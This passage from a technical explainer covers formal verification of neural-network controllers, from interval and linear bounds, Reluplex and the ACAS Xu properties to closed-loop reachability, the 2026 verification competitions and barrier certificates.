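(probability of the scene in service) / (probability of the scene in the simulation).

Suppose the road is wet on one drive in 1,000, 40% of wet drives end in a crash, and dry drives never do. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.04%. A thousand ordinary simulations would include one wet drive on average, and the chance that none of them would end in a crash is about two in three.

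Now we make the road wet in half of the 1,000 simulations. About 200 of the 500 wet runs crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004,

or 0.04%, with a standard error of about 6% of that figure. Ordinary sampling would need about 625,000 runs to be as precise.

The method depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. If the car also crashes on ice and the simulation never includes ice, the estimate leaves those crashes out. The estimate also depends on how often roads are assumed to be wet. If they are wet on one drive in 100, ten times as often as assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

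### How many road miles would be enough?

Driving on real roads avoids the question of whether the simulator is accurate, but it takes a long time to produce evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

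Companies often retrain their networks, which makes this even harder, because miles driven by the old network are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike. The roads also matter, since 275 million miles in dry, sunny cities would provide little evidence about driving in snow. Koren and colleagues similarly argue that road tests alone don't cover enough of the critical situations.

Fleets have since become large enough to answer part of the question. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Such crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show a difference.

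Even 100 million miles, which Waymo passed in July 2025, is too few to draw firm conclusions about deaths. At the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one death over that distance, and about a third of the time they would cause none.

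## Bounding what the network can output

The proof for the braking car was short because the car's rule was a single comparison with 62 m. Finding the largest possible output of a neural network is much harder. A verification tool therefore takes a region of inputs, such as every gap between 79 and 100 m, and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in that region.

The networks in this section consist mostly of layers of simple units called *nodes*. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a function called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) to the total z:

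ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A node with a positive total is *active* and passes the total on unchanged, while a node with a negative total is *inactive* and outputs 0. Without this bend at zero, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and its output would be easy to bound.

### A two-node network worked by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

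At most one of the two nodes is active at a time, and it outputs the absolute value of x, so y ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 1.5.

*Interval arithmetic* tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since x lies between −1 and 1, the first node's output lies between 0 and 1. The second node takes −x, so its output has the same range. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2, so the tool can't prove that y stays below 1.5 and returns "unknown". The upper bound is too high because the calculation treats the nodes as if they had separate inputs, when y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

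The range from 0 to 2 is an *over-approximation*, meaning it contains every output that can occur and some that can't. A method is *sound* if it never reports "verified" for a system that violates the specification. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow.

*Linear relaxation* keeps formulas in x instead of plain numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which is (x + 1)/2. The corresponding line for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. Their sum is

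(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which leaves the exact maximum, and the tool can report "verified".

Splitting the region also works. If x is between −1 and 0, the first node outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so interval arithmetic gives 0 to 1. The other half gives the same range. The answer is exact, but the tool has to do the calculation twice.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

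CROWN, a widely used method, applies linear relaxation to whole networks. If a node's total z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tool encloses the node between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any slope from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, ReLU is already a straight line over the range and needs no approximation.

The tool combines these lines across the layers until it has a single linear bound on the quantity that it wants to prove positive. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this bound as

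F(x) ≥ a·x + b

for every x in the region. For the specification above, F would be 1.5 − y. The right-hand side is lowest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the top. If even that value is positive, the specification holds throughout the region.

Linear bounds are not always tight enough. Add two nodes to the example:

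y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The output now rises from 0 at x = 0 to its true maximum of 0.5 at x = ±0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = ±1. The first two nodes still add up to at most 1, and the two new terms subtract at least 0, so the upper bound is 1. No other choice of slopes tightens it.

Now split the region at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second and fourth nodes are inactive, which leaves x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5). With a slope of ½, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least (x − 0.5)/2, so

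y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

By symmetry, the other half gives the same bound. A slope of 0 or 1 would have left the bound at 1, so an extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

*Branch and bound* turns this into a routine:

1. Calculate bounds for the region.
2. If they prove the specification, discard the region.
3. If a tested point in the region violates the specification, stop and return that point.
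4. Otherwise split the region and repeat for each piece.

A tool can split the range of an input, or it can split a node by treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of an image's 3,072 inputs would give more pieces than any computer could handle. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and nodes for larger ReLU networks. Graphics processors help because the pieces are independent. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can process tens of thousands of them at once.

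How much splitting helps depends on the networks. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 neural network verification competition, searches for counterexamples and then uses linear bounds, but never splits. On a set of aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the best tools proved all 139. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of 121, so splitting could have added at most one proof.

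### Exact solving and NP-completeness

Once a tool has fixed every node as active or inactive, the network is linear, and standard methods can determine whether a violating input exists. Checking every combination gives an exact answer, but n nodes have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoid most of these combinations. Their method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Their worked example uses the same two-node network as above, with x between 0 and 1, and asks whether the output can be at least 0.5:

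1. Set every value to 0, then raise the output to 0.5 to meet the requirement.
2. Raise the first node's output to 0.5, so that the sum is right.
3. That node's total is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so raise the total to 0.5.
4. Set x to 0.5 to match. The second node's total becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0.

Everything is now consistent, so x = 0.5 is an answer, found without splitting any node into cases. On larger networks, Reluplex splits a node only after five attempts to repair it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the nodes often settled all the others.

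They also proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, which is quick. But no known method can find a counterexample, or rule one out, for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. It converts 3-SAT logic puzzles, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, into networks. A puzzle with v variables and c conditions becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden nodes, and a violating input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

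NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a particular network will be hard to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of the puzzle networks. NP-completeness also doesn't limit methods that may answer "unknown", such as interval arithmetic, which is always quick, even when its ranges are too wide to be useful.

### Sizes and times in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks of very different sizes. In the table, a parameter is an adjustable number such as a weight, and the last column shows how many questions the best tool settled by a proof or a counterexample.

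| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Logic puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

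The largest network, VGG-16, was easier to verify than some smaller ones. The questions about it concern whether small changes to an image can alter its classification, and some allow only a single pixel to change. With such small changes, most nodes are either always active or always inactive, so the tool has little to approximate. By contrast, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 image questions that the organisers included because many were slow to solve.

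α,β-CROWN won the competition. The runner-up, Vibecheck, came from two researchers who built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. One of them, Stanley Bak, had earlier studied what happens when the aircraft networks in the first row actually steer an aircraft.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the system that gives turn advice to unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB. Clavière and colleagues explain that this is too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to approximate the tables in about 3 MB. The system picks a network according to the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

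Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, each of which links a region of inputs to the scores. The table shows seven of them.

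| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | similar to property 1 | "clear of conflict" never scores worst | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 h |
| 3 and 4 | intruder directly ahead | never "clear of conflict" | proved for all 42 tested | 11 h for both |
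| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right turn | proved for the 1 tested | 5 h |
| 7 | large vertical separation | never a strong turn | timed out on the 1 tested | – |
| 8 | large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated by the 1 tested | 11 h |

Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each for one network. These were large problems at the time, since earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues also tried eight simpler problems on general-purpose solvers with a four-hour limit. The best of these solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in 93 seconds or less.

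Progress since then has been rapid. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. In 2026, PyRAT proved the property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, not counting start-up time. Better hardware accounts for some of the difference. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, including those on which Reluplex had timed out.

Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away.

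### Correct advice and a collision

The braking car followed its rule, "if the distance is 62 m or less, brake", even when it crashed on the wet road. The rule doesn't account for how strong the brakes are.

Properties 3 and 4 have the same gap. They guarantee a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn begins early enough or that the next second's advice continues it. To verify those, a tool has to check the closed loop, meaning the network's advice and the aircraft's motion together over time. The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report includes a closed-loop benchmark of this kind for VerticalCAS, a related system that advises whether to climb or descend.

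In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions in the closed loop. They made the task easy for the controller by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft could fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s. Each run began with the two more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's range. The analysis checked every second for a collision, defined as the two coming within 500 ft horizontally at the same height.

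Their method doesn't bound the network's output at all. Instead, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the tool can simply run it on each one that matters. To keep that number down, the tool works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell and the advice that led to it, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
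3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network really would have given that advice.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which makes the cell safe, or until the aircraft are out of range of each other, which reveals a path from a permitted start to a collision.

A grid spacing of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees gave 4 cells for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, and 240 for heading. Multiplying these together, and then by five possible previous advisories and two cases for vertical motion, gives 1,267,200 cells to check.

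The proof failed, usually within a minute. Because rounding could have caused the collision, Bak and Tran replayed each path with the original networks, without rounding. If the collision had disappeared, they would have refined the grid and tried again, but the first paths they replayed still ended in collisions.

In one of them, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another, more worrying case, a faster intruder approaches from behind. The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

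Random simulation also finds collisions but misses many kinds. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same height and found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million. The aircraft flew no faster than 452 ft/s in any of these collisions, whereas the backward search found a same-height collision at 882 ft/s.

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a finer grid and the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they allowed speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found a real collision at 964 ft/s.

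The successful proof applies to the controller with rounded inputs, and the original networks could still behave differently between grid points. An engineer could build the same rounding into the aircraft's controller, probably with a small loss of performance. The proof would then apply to the controller the aircraft uses, but it would still assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

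## Proving safety for a fixed time

Bak and Tran could check the closed loop by running the aircraft networks on every relevant input, because rounding left a finite number of them. Most closed-loop tools calculate with whole sets of states instead of rounding the inputs. The *reachable set* consists of all the states the closed loop can be in at a given time if it starts in the initial set. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so the tools calculate an over-approximation.

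This method, *reachability analysis*, follows the controller's own cycle:

1. Start with the initial set.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in the set.
3. Hold the command for one control period, and enclose every state that the plant can pass through in that time.
4. Check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Use the states at the end of the period as the new starting set, and go back to step 2.

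If the tool reaches the time limit without finding an overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe states, it has proved that the controller is safe up to that limit. An overlap leaves the verdict unknown, because the loop may never reach the overlapping states. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the tool must show that the whole enclosure lies inside the goal.

For step 3, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) treats the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. It then divides the control period into shorter steps and encloses the motion during each one, so the proof also covers the time between readings.

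### How error grows

Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the network's command is u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. Each step halves x, so after ten steps x is within 0.001 of zero.

With interval arithmetic, a tool records that x is between −1 and 1 and that u is between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds these ranges to get −1.5 to 1.5. To reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 while u was 0.5, but u is −0.5 when x is 1. The same error occurs at every step, so the range grows by half each time.

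| Steps | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |

The remedy is to keep the command as a formula in x. Suppose linear relaxation shows that the command is always within 0.05 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.5x, so the range of x shrinks from ±1 to ±0.55, then to ±0.325, and eventually settles near ±0.1. The bound on the network is still inexact, but the error no longer builds up because the calculation now includes the controller's pull towards zero.

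Error also comes from the shapes a tool uses to store sets. For example, a plant with two state variables might rotate every state by 45 degrees around the origin in each step. Eight steps make a full turn, so a square of starting states ends up exactly where it began. If the tool can only store upright boxes, it has to draw a new upright square around the tilted one at each step, √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the computed square is 16 times as wide as the true one. Engineers call this *wrapping error*.

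### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

A *zonotope* is a shape made from a centre point c and several line segments g:

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₖgₖ, where each ξ can be anything from −1 to 1.

A square is a zonotope with two segments. To rotate it by 45 degrees, the tool rotates both segments. The result is exact, so the square in the example never grows. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products of the ξs, so they can have curved sides.

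A ReLU network can bend a set into a shape with dents, which an ordinary zonotope cannot represent exactly. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use *hybrid zonotopes*, which add switches that can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of the switches can give a separate piece of the set, which is enough to represent ReLU exactly. Because n switches allow up to 2ⁿ pieces, Zhang and Xu use a limited number of switches, on the nodes where a straight-line approximation would be loosest, and approximate the rest.

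A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that is certain to contain the polynomial's error. For example, when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x is x plus an error of at most 0.021 either way. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating with these models. A tool adds two models by adding their polynomials and their intervals. It multiplies them by multiplying the polynomials and bounding the remaining terms, so x·sin x becomes x² plus an error of at most 0.5 × 0.021, or about 0.01, either way.

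In a closed loop, the polynomials are usually functions of the *initial* state. After ten steps of the halving example, the model is the starting value divided by 1,024, with no information lost. With a real network and plant, the error intervals still accumulate. When they become too large, Le and colleagues absorb them into the polynomial part, a step called *shrink wrapping*.

Some tools convert the Taylor model to a box before passing it to the network, which discards the relations between the variables. Shen and Chou avoid this by bounding the network's output above and below with linear functions that have the same slope. The output is then a linear formula plus an error interval, which is a Taylor model.

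Splitting the initial set reduces every kind of error. On the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the error interval for sin x is 0.041 wide. If the tool splits the range at zero and fits a new line to each half, each interval is 0.010 wide, but the tool then has to run the whole analysis on every piece. In one test by Shen and Chou, splitting the set into eight pieces cut the volume of the enclosure by 70% and took only a little over twice as long, because a graphics processor handled the pieces in parallel.

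None of these techniques stops the growth completely. When Shen and Chou analysed a quadrotor controller for five times their usual duration, the enclosure became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the ranges of the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced this to 24% and, in the cases that stayed finite, cut the enclosure's median volume from 19 to 6 times that of the states found by simulation.

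### The 2026 closed-loop competition

Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several controllers or specifications. The table covers all of them except the VerticalCAS aircraft system. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
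| Cart with a rotating weight: stay in range | verified, 9 s | verified, 3 s | – | verified, 66 s |
| Same cart: reach a target (two controllers) | verified, 2 and 5 s | verified, 6 and 7 s | verified, under 0.1 s each | verified, 0.1 s each |
| Small vehicle: reach a target | verified, 8 s | verified, 11 s | – | verified, 7 s |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4 s | verified, 0.6 s | falsified | verified, 4 s |
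| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 14 min |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Airplane | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Attitude of a rigid body | verified, 5 s | verified, 3 s | unclear | verified, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 58 min | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
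| Robot navigation, standard training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 8 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | verified in part, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

All four tools verified the cruise-control benchmark, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Because immrax assumes continuous readings, its proof and its opposite result on the single pendulum strictly speaking apply to a different closed loop.

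The competition report contradicts itself about immrax's result on the attitude benchmark. The results table lists the benchmark as falsified, but the text about immrax describes it as verified. A later passage names attitude control as a case where continuous reading changed the outcome, which fits the table. Without a published counterexample, it is safer not to count this result as verified or falsified.

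The two double-pendulum controllers face different specifications, so the results don't show which is better, even though the "more robust" one appears less safe. The "less robust" controller must keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.7 and 2 for one second, while the "more robust" one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Every run starts with all four values between 1 and 1.3, so the "more robust" controller has much less room.

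Some proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. CORA verified the balanced pole only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the original initial set, but its developers succeeded with a set one hundredth as wide in six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the original volume.

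Nobody has solved the docking benchmark. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre between it and its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this rule, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The spacecraft can also start close to the limit. At the nearest starting point, 99 m away, it can start at up to 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small over-approximation crosses it. JuliaReach did complete a proof when its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

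The networks were small, with at most about a thousand nodes and five hidden layers. Tools that check only the network can handle far larger ones, such as the image classifier VGG-16. In a closed loop, the tool has to bound the network again at every control period, starting from a set that includes the error from all the earlier periods. The balanced pole is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the tool has to bound the network 500 times.

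### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, consists of nine small networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot may have received a second earlier. In the benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above an intruder and is descending towards it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 ft for the next ten seconds.

The advice doesn't fully determine how the aircraft moves, because pilots pull up more or less sharply. When the advice is "do not descend" or "climb", the benchmark allows accelerations of 8.0, 9.4 or 10.7 ft/s². A proof should cover every sequence of these choices. Since some tools can't do this efficiently, the organisers also allow them to fix one response for the whole run, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

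| Initial climb rate | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach, which tried only the middle response, agrees on its four.

We can reproduce the differing results by hand. Suppose an aircraft is 129 ft above the intruder and descending at 22.5 ft/s, and the system advises the pilot to stop descending from the first second. With the middle response, the gap after one, two and three seconds is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 ft. With the gentlest response, it is 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 ft, which violates the specification.

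The system therefore fails the full specification at −22.5 ft/s, and the "verified" result for the middle response is misleading on its own. The result at −19.5 ft/s is also weaker than it looks, because always choosing the acceleration that reduces the gap most in the next second may not lead to the smallest gap later. The pilot's response affects the advice that follows.

However, the violations aren't near-collisions. The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so after three seconds they still have 22 seconds left.

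### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the competition steer a robot round an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. The first was trained on individual states, as is standard, and the second on whole sets of states. Both meet the specification, but the second was much easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first, but only 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

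Two networks can give identical commands and still differ in how tightly a tool can bound their outputs. Suppose we add two nodes to a network, each computing ReLU(x), with weights of 5 and −5. They always cancel, so the controller behaves as before. But if x is between −1 and 1 and the tool encloses each node between its own pair of lines, it can only bound their sum between −2.5 and 2.5. Ordinary training doesn't penalize such cancellations.

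Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, discourage them directly. They add the volume of the reachable-set enclosures to the penalty that training reduces:

Σₜ Πᵢ (upper limit of variable i at time t − lower limit).

In each round of training, a fast verifier calculates the enclosures, and the training procedure adjusts the controller's weights to make the enclosures smaller. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a simulated vehicle, multiplying the enclosure-size term in the training objective by 4 for one and by 0.05 for the other. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but the enclosures were much tighter for the first. Shen and Chou got similar results for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes objects, though performance at the task itself was slightly worse.

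A penalty only encourages small enclosures, so the finished controller still needs a proof. The method also doesn't work for a controller that an engineer can't change, for example because a supplier built it.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran did with rounded inputs. Without rounding, this is harder than working forwards, because a network calculates commands from states, not the other way round.

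When there are disturbances, we have to distinguish states that *may* lead to a target from states that *must*. If we add a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction to the halving example, the next state is 0.5x ± 0.1. If the target is the range from 2 to 3, any x between 3.8 and 6.2 may land there, but only an x between 4.2 and 5.8 must.

If the target is an unsafe region, the tool overestimates the set of states that *may* reach it, so that it misses none. If the target is a goal, the tool underestimates the set of states that *must* reach it, because a larger set could include states from which a disturbance might keep the run from reaching the goal.

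In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate both the states that may reach a target and the states that must. To find states that may reach it, they start with the system's whole operating range and bound the network and plant over it. These loose bounds rule out some states, so they calculate tighter bounds over the range that remains, and repeat. For the attitude benchmark, this made the final set about 200 times smaller. To find states that must reach a goal, they sample points, fit a box inside the region of successful points, and then run a forward analysis to prove that every state in the box reaches the goal.

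FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis. For a run of 50 steps, it might work forwards for 47 steps from the initial set and backwards for 3 steps from the unsafe states. The controller is safe if the forward sets never touch the unsafe states and the last forward set doesn't touch any of the backward sets. To prove that the controller reaches a goal, the last forward set must lie inside the set of states that are guaranteed to reach it.

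The team trained three controllers for each system, and the table gives times for the largest. A single forward analysis checks both the goal and the unsafe states, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Forward analysis only | FABRIC: goal | FABRIC: unsafe states | FABRIC: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Small vehicle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s | 793 s |
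| Attitude of a rigid body | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s | 14,841 s |

On the small vehicle, FABRIC is about seven times as fast for each requirement alone and 3.7 times as fast for both together. On the cart, the backward analysis takes more time than it saves. On the attitude benchmark, FABRIC helps only if the specification has no goal. An engineer might therefore try it when forward analysis is slow and the main concern is avoiding unsafe states.

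### Branch and bound on the whole closed loop

Most of the tools so far analyse the network with one method and the plant with another. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande and colleagues put straight-line bounds on the plant's equations as well. The whole run, with the network and plant repeated at every step, then becomes one large calculation that a network verifier can handle. Their tool, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to this calculation. If the bounds are too loose, it can split a network node, the initial set, or the range of a state variable partway through the run. With the same number of pieces, splitting partway through gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

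In a comparison with five other tools on benchmarks from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER was credited with solving 10 of 12 problems, and CORA, the next best, with 8. But in four of the 12, the specification doesn't hold, and a tool got credit just for computing the reachable set. The table shows the other eight, where the specification holds.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 60 s |
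| Cart with a rotating weight: stay in range | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3.5 s | unknown |
| Small vehicle | 79 s | 13 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 865 s | 265 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 106 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | unknown | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | unknown |

On these, CLIPPER leads CORA by only six proofs to five, and CORA was faster on three of the five that both verified. All three involve a vehicle that turns. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was likely faster there because of wrapping error in CLIPPER, which stores its sets as upright boxes. CLIPPER's advantage is much clearer over older tools that also combine network and plant in one calculation. On the small vehicle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the two older tools took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours.

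Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA's method works poorly on systems with many state variables. But CORA verified both the attitude and quadrotor benchmarks in the 2026 competition, in 5 and 33 seconds, so its failures here may have more to do with how the team converted the benchmarks.

CLIPPER never split a network node on these benchmarks, because most of the error came from the plant. Of the 500 nodes in the small vehicle's controller, only seven could be either active or inactive in the first pass. For controllers of this size, better bounds on the equations of motion would probably help more than better bounds on the network.

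CLIPPER and FABRIC both work with a simplified plant that moves in jumps, each calculated from the rate of change at the start of the step. A real plant's rate of change varies during the step, so the jumps can differ from the true motion and can skip over a target. Three specifications that competition tools had verified for the continuous plant fail for the simplified one. One is the single pendulum's, and the other two require the cart to reach a target. To apply either tool's proof to a real vehicle, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the jumps and the true motion, for example by including it as a disturbance.

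## Proving safety for unlimited time

A proof that a controller is safe for five seconds doesn't show that it is safe afterwards. In the cruise-control example, the rear car that held its speed met its five-second specification but hit the car in front just after the tenth second. An engineer can try to extend the proof to a longer period, but the over-approximation tends to grow with every control period. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that in practice this limits such guarantees to a matter of seconds, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

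An *invariant* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains the whole initial set and no unsafe states, the loop is safe forever. To prove that a set is an invariant, we only need to show that every run that starts a control period in the set stays in it until the next reading. The same argument then applies to every later period.

In the halving example from the previous section, the range from −1 to 1 is a simple invariant. Linear bounds on the network showed that one step takes any x in this range to a value between −0.55 and 0.55. The new range lies inside the old one, so this one step of calculation proves that x stays between −1 and 1 forever.

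A set of safe states isn't always an invariant. For example, the set of states where the gap is above zero includes the state of a car that is 1 m from a stopped obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. The gap will reach zero almost at once, so an invariant has to exclude states like this too.

### Three conditions on a barrier certificate

A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant with a formula. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

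1. B is zero or negative everywhere in the initial set.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, the motion of the closed loop makes it fall, so dB/dt < 0.

Suppose a run reached an unsafe state. B would start at or below zero and end above zero. Since B changes continuously, there would be a last moment when B was zero before it turned positive, and B could not be falling at that moment. The third condition rules this out, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

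For example, take a car that is x metres to one side of the centre of its lane. The controller steers it back, and gusts of wind push it sideways at up to 0.1 m/s:

ẋ = −0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1.

The car starts within 0.5 m of the centre, and 2 m or more is unsafe. Try B = x² − 1. It is at most −0.75 in the initial set and at least 3 in the unsafe states. It is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, where

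dB/dt = 2x·ẋ = −x² + 2xw ≤ −1 + 0.2 = −0.8.

All three conditions hold, so the car never strays more than 1 m from the centre. We didn't have to follow a single run.

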